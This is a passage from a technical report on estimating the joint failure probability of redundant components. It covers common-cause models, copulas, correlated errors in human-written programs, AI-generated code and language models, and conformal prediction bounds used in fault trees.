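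If all three sensors encountered the same 1,000 pedestrians, the analyst can get a tighter bound by counting failed votes. Sensor 1 missed nobody and sensor 2 missed one pedestrian, so the voter would have failed at most once. The 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.0047, again with no assumption about how the sensors' misses are related.

Ferson and colleagues argue that analysts should assume independence only when they can justify it, and otherwise assume nothing about dependence. This is sound advice for finding out how much a result depends on assuming independence. But engineers who assumed nothing about dependence throughout a fault tree could never claim a benefit from redundancy, because the upper limit for an AND gate would be the failure probability of its most reliable component.

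### Common-cause models

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause, such as a fire, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance error. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include such failures. As Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes it, β is the probability that when one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. A channel's failure probability p thus splits into a part βp, which all channels share, and a part (1 − β)p, which is independent. For a vote among three equal channels, the failure probability is roughly

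βp + 3(1 − β)²p².

With p = 2 × 10⁻³ and β = 1%, independent failures contribute 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and common failures add 2 × 10⁻⁵. A 1% share of common failures therefore more than doubles the total.

Adding channels shrinks the independent part of the system's failure probability but leaves βp unchanged, so redundancy cannot improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β. Littlewood cites hardware data with β between 0.07 and 0.4, which would limit the improvement to between 14-fold and 2.5-fold. In one of his examples, a system that needs two of its three channels must have a failure probability below 10⁻³. Each channel could have a failure probability of up to 0.018 if the channels failed independently, but realistic common causes lower this limit to 0.005.

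Littlewood doubts that β stays constant when engineers improve the channels. Testing may remove faults in single channels but leave the shared ones. In the example above, if testing cuts the independent part of p tenfold and leaves the shared part unchanged, β rises from 1% to 9%. The voter's failure probability is then 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, but an analyst who still uses 1% calculates 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which kind of fault testing removes.

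The beta-factor model is also limited for a voter because it only allows either one channel or all channels to fail, while two failed channels are enough to defeat the vote. The alpha-factor model, which dominates in nuclear risk assessment, covers the cases in between. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define αₖ in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* as the share of failure events in a group of components that disable exactly k of them.

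Suppose that, of 100 failure events in a group of three sensors, 97 involved one sensor, two involved two sensors and one involved all three. The alpha factors are then 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The events average 1.04 misses each, and three sensors with a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻³ average 0.006 misses per encounter, so failure events occur in 0.58% of encounters. The 3% of events that involve at least two sensors add 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to the voter's failure probability, about fourteen times the contribution from independent failures.

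### Where the parameters come from

US nuclear analysts estimate alpha factors from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. They combine the recorded events with a prior based on wider experience, as they do for single components. Alpha factors vary with the cause of failure and the type of component. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report that 1.1% of all failure events disable both pumps of a pair, compared with 3.5% of events with an environmental cause. The average prior values are 40 to 70% lower for pumps and generators than for all components together, and two to three times higher for strainers, which filter debris out of water.

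Finer categories leave fewer events in each, and the events are becoming scarcer. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020. Only two of the 13 were complete common-cause failures. Ma and colleagues expect that estimation will become increasingly difficult and may need a new method. The NRC notes that uncertainty about which components belong in a common-cause group can also lead to overestimates of risk.

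Rare failures make the shared part hard to estimate because only failures provide information about it. The voter's sensors produced three misses in 1,000 encounters. Even if each miss involved a different pedestrian, the 95% upper bound on the share of failure events that involve several sensors would be 63%. Lowering that bound to 3% takes about 100 failure events, none of them shared. At a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻³ per sensor, this requires about 17,000 encounters, and sensors ten times more reliable would need ten times as many.

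Without data on dependence, analysts can ask experts to judge it. Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, use a coefficient that runs from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect dependence, and translate verbal judgments into ranges of that coefficient. "Very weak" dependence covers 0.005 to 0.2. If the joint probability is interpolated linearly between the two extremes, two sensors with very weak dependence and miss probabilities of 2 × 10⁻³ each would both miss with a probability between 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. That is 3.5 to 100 times the probability under independence, 4 × 10⁻⁶.

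### Correlations and copulas

Dependence between two events can also take the form of a correlation coefficient r. If 1 stands for a miss and 0 for a detection, r is the ordinary correlation between the two sensors' series of zeros and ones, and

P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If two sensors each have a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻³, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the probability that both miss from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. When failures are rare, even a correlation that would be negligible in most statistical work greatly increases the probability of joint failure.

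The probabilities of two events limit how strongly they can be correlated. Ferson and colleagues show that for events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, the correlation r can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831. An analyst who enters −1 gets an impossible joint probability of −0.124.

A copula is a function that turns the separate probabilities of events into a joint probability, and it never produces impossible values. The product ab is the copula for independence, and the two limits for AND in the Boole-Fréchet bounds are the copulas for the extreme cases. The Frank family connects all three with a parameter that can take any value from −1 to 1:

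P(A and B) = logₛ[1 + (sᵃ − 1)(sᵇ − 1)/(s − 1)], where s = tan(π(1 − r)/4).

The Frank copula's parameter is also called a correlation, but it means something different. In the example from Ferson and colleagues, with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101 by the first formula and 0.0695 by Frank's. The gap is much wider for rare failures. With miss probabilities of 2 × 10⁻³, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint probability above its value under independence 100-fold by the first formula and by 17% with the Frank copula. Matching the effect of an ordinary correlation of 0.01 takes a Frank parameter of about 0.997. An analyst who picks the Frank copula for convenience and enters a moderate value is therefore nearly assuming independence.

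With three sensors, even correct pairwise probabilities do not determine the voter's failure probability. If each pair misses together with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, the voter's failure probability is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ if every joint miss involves all three sensors and 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ if none does.

### Demands that are hard for every component

If engineers know the shared cause, they can include it in the tree, like the shared power supply in the earlier example. They can also include a condition such as fog, which makes misses more likely but not certain. They calculate the voter's failure probability separately for fog and clear weather, treating the sensors as independent within each, and then average the two results, weighted by how often each condition occurs.

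Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, extended this idea from two conditions to every possible input. They studied systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. Separate teams write the versions, and many engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In their model, θ(x) is the share of all programs that teams might write for the task that would fail on input x. Later authors call it the difficulty of x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

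P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Even programs written in complete isolation therefore tend to fail together, because an input that makes one program fail is probably a hard input for the others too. The departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on its average level, so a low average failure rate is not evidence of independence.

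The formula has the same form as the one for two valves with a shared unknown failure probability. But the variance here comes from real differences between demands, so testing does not reduce it, whereas the variance for the valves comes from the analyst's ignorance of that probability and shrinks with more tests.

For the voter, suppose that 1% of encounters are hard, that each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in hard encounters and 0.1% in the rest, and that the sensors' misses are independent within each kind of encounter. The voter's formula for equal sensors, 3θ² − 2θ³, then applies to each kind separately.

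| Encounters | Share | Miss probability per sensor | Voter fails, given this kind | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.028 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Other | 99% | 0.001 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each sensor's average miss probability is 0.00199, close to that of sensor 2 in the original example. If the sensors failed independently, the voter would fail with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. It actually fails with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, 24 times as often. Hard encounters account for half of each sensor's misses but 99% of the failed votes. When one sensor misses a pedestrian, each of the others has a 5% chance of missing the same one, compared with 0.2% under independence.

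A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem, because it would include only about ten hard encounters, and in three out of four such tests the voter would not fail once. If engineers can recognise hard encounters in advance, they can test those separately. Testing 1,000 hard encounters would measure the 10% miss rate to within about two percentage points. It would take 100,000 encounters in ordinary driving to get that many hard ones.

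The calculation still assumes that the sensors fail independently within each category, so the division into hard and other encounters must also be fine enough for that to be true. If a tenth of the hard encounters defeat every sensor and the rest defeat none, each sensor still misses 10% of the pedestrians in hard encounters. Its own record looks the same, but the voter now fails with probability 1.0 × 10⁻³.

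Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they tried several invented distributions. In one, all programs are correct on 99% of inputs, no input makes more than 10% of them fail, and the average failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five versions would have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹. With the varying difficulty, it takes seventeen versions to achieve this. On any input where more than half of the programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Because the distributions were invented, these calculations don't show how often such effects occur in practice. Soon afterwards, Knight and Leveson tested 27 real programs and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

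The model also applies to hardware. Littlewood describes a version that Hughes published in 1987, in which environments vary in how much they stress a component. If 10% of environments make every pump fail and the others make none fail, a second pump of the same type is useless. This extreme case is the beta-factor model with β = 1.

### Components with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both versions fail becomes

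E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

The sensors might instead find different encounters hard, perhaps because of glare for the camera, fog for the lidar and metal barriers for the radar. If each sensor still misses 10% of pedestrians in its hardest 1% of encounters and 0.1% in the rest, the voter fails with probability 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. That is a quarter less than under independence, and about one thirtieth of the figure for sensors that find the same encounters hard. Compared with independence, differences between the sensors can lower the failure probability by at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, while shared difficulty can raise it by hundreds of times that amount.

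Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors use different physical principles, which makes it plausible that they have different weaknesses. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, caution that this argument covers physical failures of the sensors and not design faults in the processing behind them. They also see no way at present to justify a negative covariance in a real application.

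Littlewood and colleagues point out that diversity can even make a two-out-of-three voter less reliable. For example, three rare conditions might each occur in 0.1% of encounters, never together, and each sensor might always fail in two of them. If all three sensors fail in the same two conditions, the voter fails in 0.2% of encounters. If each sensor fails in a different pair, every condition disables exactly two sensors, and the voter fails in 0.3%. With the same diversity, a system that needs only one working sensor would never fail.

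Such models can guide a design, but they rarely give a numerical estimate for a particular system. Estimating how difficult a single input is would take many separately developed versions, and a real project has two or three. The results are also averages over all the versions that teams might have written, and the actual versions may differ widely from those averages. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that two versions with failure probabilities of 10⁻³ each do not justify a claim of 10⁻⁶ for the pair, and that the pair's reliability has to be measured.

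## How often do learned components fail together?

Separately written programs and separately trained models usually fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. Within a single experiment, the excess can range from almost nothing for one pair to a thousandfold for another. An analyst can therefore infer little about an AND gate from the low failure rates of its two components without also knowing how often the second fails on the demands where the first fails.

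### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic test of independence used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and a program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. All 27 programs then processed the same million inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

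The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. If failures at these rates were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

For some pairs, the excess was much larger than tenfold. One program failed 323 times and another, from the other university, 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3, but the second program failed every time the first did. An AND gate over the two would fail with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is about a thousand times the product of their failure probabilities and the highest value possible given those probabilities. Another pair, with 1,149 and 9,656 failures, shared 15, close to the 11 expected under independence.

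Shared misconceptions explain some of the overlap. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, all 37 on inputs where the first program also failed.

The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming, the practice of running several separately written programs and voting on their output. Algirdas Avizienis, one of its inventors, and three former students objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity and that the programs were poorly tested. In their own later study, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure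 rates. They added that counting identical faults does not measure joint failure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they studied and did not call voting useless. In their data, a vote among three programs had an average failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵, about one-seventeenth that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced the failure probability more than 600-fold.

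### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents made 69 attempts across five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. More than half of these programs never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

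This 3.7-fold excess understates the problem for a voter, because each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among three of them would fail on an average of 0.3 of the million inputs. It actually failed on 131. That is still only a third of the single-program average of 387, but the benefit was uneven, since 68% of all possible trios never failed and the rest failed 416 times on average. Most of the faulty programs shared a geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

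*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and twelve models, because a single specification with one awkward clause might be unrepresentative. It left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences. Failures overlapped significantly more than independence predicts in 66% of pairs of solutions on ordinary tests, and in 72% on edge cases such as maximum-size inputs. A majority vote among five solutions raised the probability of passing every test from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain.

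### Language models answering questions

Two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. Whether that matters depends on the system. If one correct answer is enough to prevent harm, the top event is that both models are wrong. If the system stops safely whenever the models disagree, the top event also requires them to give the same wrong answer, and its probability is

P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong).

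*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second factor, how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, for more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. The measured rates are about two to three times what an analyst would get by assuming random wrong answers. They do not show how often both models are wrong, which is what an ordinary AND gate requires.

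Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

A κ of zero means that two models' errors are independent. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. When a question has only two possible answers and two equally accurate models each commit to one, κ equals the ordinary correlation between their errors. If each of these models is wrong on 1% of questions, both would be wrong on 0.01% if their errors were independent, but on 0.11% if κ is 0.1. With more than two answers, κ mixes joint failure with agreement on the wrong answer, so it cannot be converted into a probability for an AND gate.

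In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted joint failures directly by giving the same questions to up to 67 models. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Task | Questions | Best model wrong | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 54 | 17 |
| Programming | 63 | 11 | 5 |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| Science, free response | 79 | 18 | 10 |

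On nearly a third of the mathematics questions that the best model failed, all 66 other models failed too, so no backup from this pool could have caught those failures. As with the three-sensor voter, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. A Gaussian copula fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicts that all 67 models fail together on 2.3% of the questions, but the observed share is 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

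The last two rows come from the same collection of science questions. When 52 models choose from a few options, some are likely to guess correctly, which hides questions that none of them can answer. When Chen removed the options, every model failed more than half of the questions that the best model failed. A multiple-choice test can therefore greatly underestimate the joint failure rate of components that must produce their own answers.

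### Cameras, lidars and radars

Independence is a more plausible assumption for different kinds of sensors than for language models, but there is little evidence on how often such sensors miss together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of sunlight, which can blind a camera without affecting a radar's distance measurements. It also lists cases in which independence can break down, such as software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, and bad weather that coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that analysts cannot simply assume neural networks are independent, even when the networks process different sources of data, but its experiments do not directly apply to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar.

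Some backup sensors miss so much that it matters little whether their failures are independent. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radar misses 78% of pedestrians and 36% of cars in the training data of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. If the radar's misses were independent of the camera's, the two together would still miss 78% as many pedestrians as the camera alone. With the worst possible dependence, they would miss as many as the camera alone, only 28% more than under independence. *TransCAR* attributes the radar's misses to its low position and narrow vertical field of view, so a different installation might do better. Dependence matters far more for sensors as reliable as those in the three-sensor voter, but it can't be determined from single-sensor miss rates.

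### What reduces the overlap?

Models from different developers fail together slightly less often. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points on one set of questions and by 2 on the other. Ron and colleagues tested coding agents and found that 65% of pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of separate models to build and test software, calls having different vendors weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base models.

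The evidence that using different architectures reduces shared failures is weaker still. In Kim and colleagues' data, a shared base architecture raised agreement by 8 points, but models with neither developer nor architecture in common still agreed on about 40% of their joint errors. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that even Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, may not add much diversity. None of these studies isolates the effect of training data, because they compare existing models that differ in many ways. Changing the prompt barely changed the overlap that Nogueira and colleagues measured.

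It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In the code study, however, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models than the weaker models' failures did. Part of the difference may be that the first two studies consider which wrong answer a model chooses, while the code study considers only whether it fails.

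Choosing components for their measured differences looks more promising than relying on labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write from how well a compression program could shorten their responses together. Groups of five models selected for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. This gain is useful but tiny compared with what independence would bring. Adding weaker models for diversity can also reduce accuracy. On Chen's harder multiple-choice questions, a vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it.

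### Measuring joint failure

To measure joint failure, engineers run all components on the same demands and record each result by demand, not just a total for each component. The probability that components A and B both fail is P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed), and engineers can estimate the second factor from the demands on which A failed. If A fails 20 times and B handles all 20 correctly, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on B's conditional failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%. This matches Chen's multiple-choice science questions, where the best model failed 20 times and at least one other model was right each time, although the match is loose because Chen picked the best model from the same results. The bound is valid even though the number of failures by A is random, as long as the demands are independent draws from the conditions of use.

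| Failures of A | Bound if B fails on none of them | Bound if B fails on one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |

If B fails on 0.2% of ordinary demands and A fails 20 times without a joint failure, the results are consistent with independence, but also with B being 70 times as likely to fail when A fails. When A fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting even these 20 failures takes about 20,000 demands. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure probabilities life-critical software must achieve.

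Splitting the joint failure probability into two factors does not tighten the bound obtained from the same data. Suppose A fails on 20 of 20,000 demands and B fails on none of those 20. Counting joint failures directly gives zero in 20,000 and a 95% upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Bounding each factor separately, with δ divided equally between them, gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting is useful when A has a much longer record than B, for example when a fleet of cars has already logged hundreds of camera misses. Engineers can then replay only those demands to B.

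A's failures in such a log must be identified without relying on B. If engineers learn that the camera missed a pedestrian only because the lidar detected the pedestrian, the log cannot include cases where both missed, and the bound is useless. Knight and Leveson found the same flaw in earlier experiments, which had accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed.

If engineers produce failures of A artificially to get more data, the bound applies only to failures of that kind. Suppose glare causes 80% of a camera's misses in normal use and fog causes the other 20%. The lidar never fails in glare but fails on half of the camera's misses in fog, so its overall probability of failing when the camera misses is 10%. An engineer who collects 300 camera misses by driving into the sun would see no lidar failures and calculate an upper bound of 1%. An engineer who collects the misses in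 fog would estimate the probability at about 50%.

Deliberate selection is still useful if the engineer bounds the lidar's failure probability separately for each cause and weights the bounds by how often each cause occurs in normal use. The weights have to come from representative driving, and δ has to cover every bound and weight. If the weights are unknown, the highest of the separate bounds is valid for any mixture of the listed causes, but not for causes the engineer left out.

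### The demands that reach a backup

A backup receives the demands on which the primary component failed, so the fault tree should use the backup's failure rate on those demands rather than on ordinary ones. The Knight-Leveson experiment ran its programs on the same inputs, so its results show how misleading the ordinary rate can be. In the table, the program with 323 failures is the primary, and four programs from the other university are possible backups.

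| Backup program | Failure rate on all inputs | Failure rate on the primary's 323 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.094% | 100% |
| 22 | 0.97% | 11% |
| 24 | 0.026% | 0% (95% bound 0.9%) |
| 25 | 0.0097% | 29% |

Individually, program 25 has the fewest failures and program 22 the most, with a hundred times as many. But as a backup for this primary, program 22 would fail less than half as often as program 25. The order also matters. If program 20 were the primary and the 323-failure program its backup, the backup would fail on 35% of the demands it received, compared with 100% in the reverse order, although the probability that both fail is the same.

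A system can rarely detect directly that its primary component has failed, so it calls the backup on a signal such as low confidence. This also sends the backup some demands that the primary would have handled correctly. The relevant rate is therefore the backup's failure rate on all demands that trigger the signal. If 2% of demands trigger it and the backup fails on 5% of those, this route contributes 10⁻³ to the system's failure probability. Using the backup's failure rate on ordinary demands, say 0.1%, would give 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is fifty times too low. The tree also needs a separate branch for primary failures that do not trigger the signal, because the system does not call the backup for those.

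The conditional rate changes when engineers update either component, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again after every model update. In the glare and fog example, suppose a new camera model eliminates all misses caused by glare. The camera now misses a fifth as many pedestrians, but all the remaining misses occur in fog, where the lidar fails half the time. The probability that the lidar fails when the camera does rises from 10% to 50%, so the two sensors miss as many pedestrians together as before. An analyst who kept using the old 10% would wrongly report a fivefold drop in joint misses.

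## What does a conformal guarantee supply for a basic event?

Split conformal prediction chooses a learned component's decision threshold and bounds how often the component's answer leaves out the truth. For a single component, this bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a component that failed a known number of times in testing. It can therefore be used in a fault tree if it bounds the probability of the event in the tree. Buehler's construction, a method for combining test records, does not work with this bound.

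### From scores to a prediction set

A trained model usually produces a number, such as the probability that an image shows a pedestrian, and someone has to set the threshold at which a car reacts. Split conformal prediction sets this threshold from data. It uses a nonconformity score, which is high when a candidate answer fits the input badly. A common score for classifiers is one minus the probability the model gives to the answer.

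1. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration sample, and compute the score of each example's true answer.
2. Choose a nominal miscoverage level α, and let l be the integer part of (n + 1)α. The threshold is the l-th highest score.
3. For a new input, output every candidate answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 1%, l is 10 and the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The true answers for nine calibration examples score above it, so the method would have left those answers out.

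The score of the new example's true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the calibration scores. The set omits that answer only if its score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. The marginal guarantee is that the probability of miscoverage is at most α. It requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. It holds even for a poor model, although the sets are then larger.

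If (n + 1)α is below 1, even the highest score is too low a threshold, and the method has to output every possible answer. A level of 1% therefore requires at least 99 examples. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods for autonomous systems, gives the general condition.

### On average, or with confidence

The marginal guarantee averages over calibration samples as well as new inputs. Engineers usually calibrate once and then use the same threshold for years, so they also need to know how much an unlucky calibration sample could raise the error rate.

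Suppose the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws from one distribution. For any probability p, there is some score that a new true answer exceeds with probability exactly p. The true miscoverage is above p only if the threshold lies below that score, which happens when at most l − 1 calibration scores exceed it. Each of the n scores does so with probability p, so

P(true miscoverage > p) = P(at most l − 1 failures in n tests, if each fails with probability p).

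Vovk derived the guarantee in this binomial form in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Equivalently, the true miscoverage follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution across calibration samples. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this result and shows that tied scores can only shift the distribution toward lower miscoverage.

For n = 999 calibration points and α = 1%, the true miscoverage follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution across calibration samples. The mean is 1%, but the miscoverage exceeds 1% in about 46% of samples, and the 95th percentile is about 1.6%. A training-conditional guarantee bounds the miscoverage for the calibration sample actually drawn, with confidence 1 − δ. To keep miscoverage at or below 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer has to lower α to 0.5%.

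| Nominal level, n = 999 | l | Calibration examples missed | 95% bound on true miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 49 | 6.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 1.57% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.30% |

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) automates this adjustment by finding the least conservative nominal level that meets a requested bound and confidence. The same formula gives the sample size an engineer needs. A 1% bound at 95% confidence requires at least 299 examples, about three times the minimum for the marginal guarantee.

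The two guarantees are easy to confuse when data are scarce. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) conclude that 30 examples of dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system that misses at most 5% of such situations, and they make clear that they mean the marginal guarantee. With 30 examples, the threshold is the highest score and the average miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%. But the true miss rate exceeds 5% in 21% of calibration samples, and the 95% confidence bound on it is 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 examples.

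Luo and colleagues argue that the marginal guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with a large fleet, because an individual driver will rarely meet more than one such situation. They worry that failures in similar situations may be correlated, although they found little correlation in two driving datasets. When cars share a threshold, an unlucky calibration also raises the miss rate of every car at once.

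For a fault tree, the marginal level is the figure to use for a mean, and the training-conditional bound for a confidence limit. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows how to convert between them. Any method that guarantees at most 1% miscoverage with 95% confidence has an average miscoverage of at most 5.95%, because it could miss everything in the remaining 5% of samples. This bound is far too pessimistic for split conformal prediction, where the beta law gives an average of 0.5%.

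Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee but not for the confidence guarantee. If the n + 1 examples are a fixed collection in random order, knowing n of them determines the last, and the probability of missing it is then either 0 or 1. However, Marques (2023), *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that the beta law holds for the long-run miss rate when the exchangeable sequence continues indefinitely.

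### The same bound as for a tested component

Setting the binomial probability above to δ gives the equation that defines the Clopper-Pearson bound for l − 1 failures in n tests. A component calibrated at 1% on 999 examples thus has the same 95% bound, 1.57%, as a fixed component that failed 9 of 999 tests.

Component testing and conformal calibration differ in which quantity varies from sample to sample. When engineers test a fixed component, its failure probability stays the same and the number of failures varies. Calibration fixes the number of failures at l − 1, while the threshold and the true miscoverage vary. With continuous scores, the conformal bound is wrong in exactly a fraction δ of samples, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound for a fixed component is conservative.

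Conformal prediction also lets an engineer choose the threshold from the test data without lowering the confidence level. Usually, an engineer who tries several options on the same data and keeps a good one has to correct for the search. With 20 candidate detectors, the Bonferroni method divides δ by 20, which raises the bound for four failures in 999 tests from 0.91% to 1.35%. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, prove that the engineer can choose the threshold by its Clopper-Pearson bound without such a correction. Raising the threshold can only add answers to a set, so every example missed at a high threshold is also missed at a lower one. The procedure can therefore pick a threshold that is too low only if the observed miscoverage is misleadingly low at the threshold where the true miscoverage equals the target.

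This exemption covers only the threshold. The textbook notes that an engineer who compares two models on the calibration sample and keeps the more accurate one loses the guarantee. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) adds that the nominal level must be fixed before anyone sees the calibration data.

Coppola and Mazo also criticise three papers that apply the guarantee to systems with no threshold left to choose. If a test run is either safe or unsafe, the score can only be 0 or 1. The conformal set contains only "safe" if enough of the runs were safe. Otherwise it contains both outcomes, so it is always correct. A controller that fails in a fifth of its runs would nearly always get the set with both outcomes, and the guarantee would hold without revealing the failure rate.

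For a fixed component, the engineer should count failures and apply Clopper and Pearson's method directly. Coppola and Mazo object to the argument for the bound, but their objection does not always change the bound's value. Putting the observed failure count into Vovk's formula gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Clopper and Pearson proved valid for a fixed component.

### Conformal levels at the gates

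A marginal level is an ordinary probability, averaged over calibration samples and demands, so the Boole-Fréchet bounds apply to it. Suppose three components have marginal levels of 1%, 1% and 0.5%. Under an OR gate, the levels add, so the output probability is at most 2.5%. This bound doesn't require independence between the failures or between the calibration samples. Under an AND gate, the upper bound is only the smallest of the three levels, 0.5%.

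If the components fail independently and have separate calibration samples, their levels multiply, here to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Sharing a calibration sample can spoil this product even when the failures are independent once the thresholds are set. Suppose two cameras run the same detector with the same threshold. The first misses with probability l/(n + 1). Its miss is evidence that the threshold is too low, and Marques's formula gives the second camera a miss probability of (l + 1)/(n + 2) after it. The probability that both miss is therefore

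l(l + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)),

which is about 1 + 1/l times the product of the two levels. The increase is 10% when l is 10 and 100% when l is 1. Three cameras with l = 1 miss together six times as often as the product suggests. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation again, with a shared threshold in place of a shared unknown failure probability.

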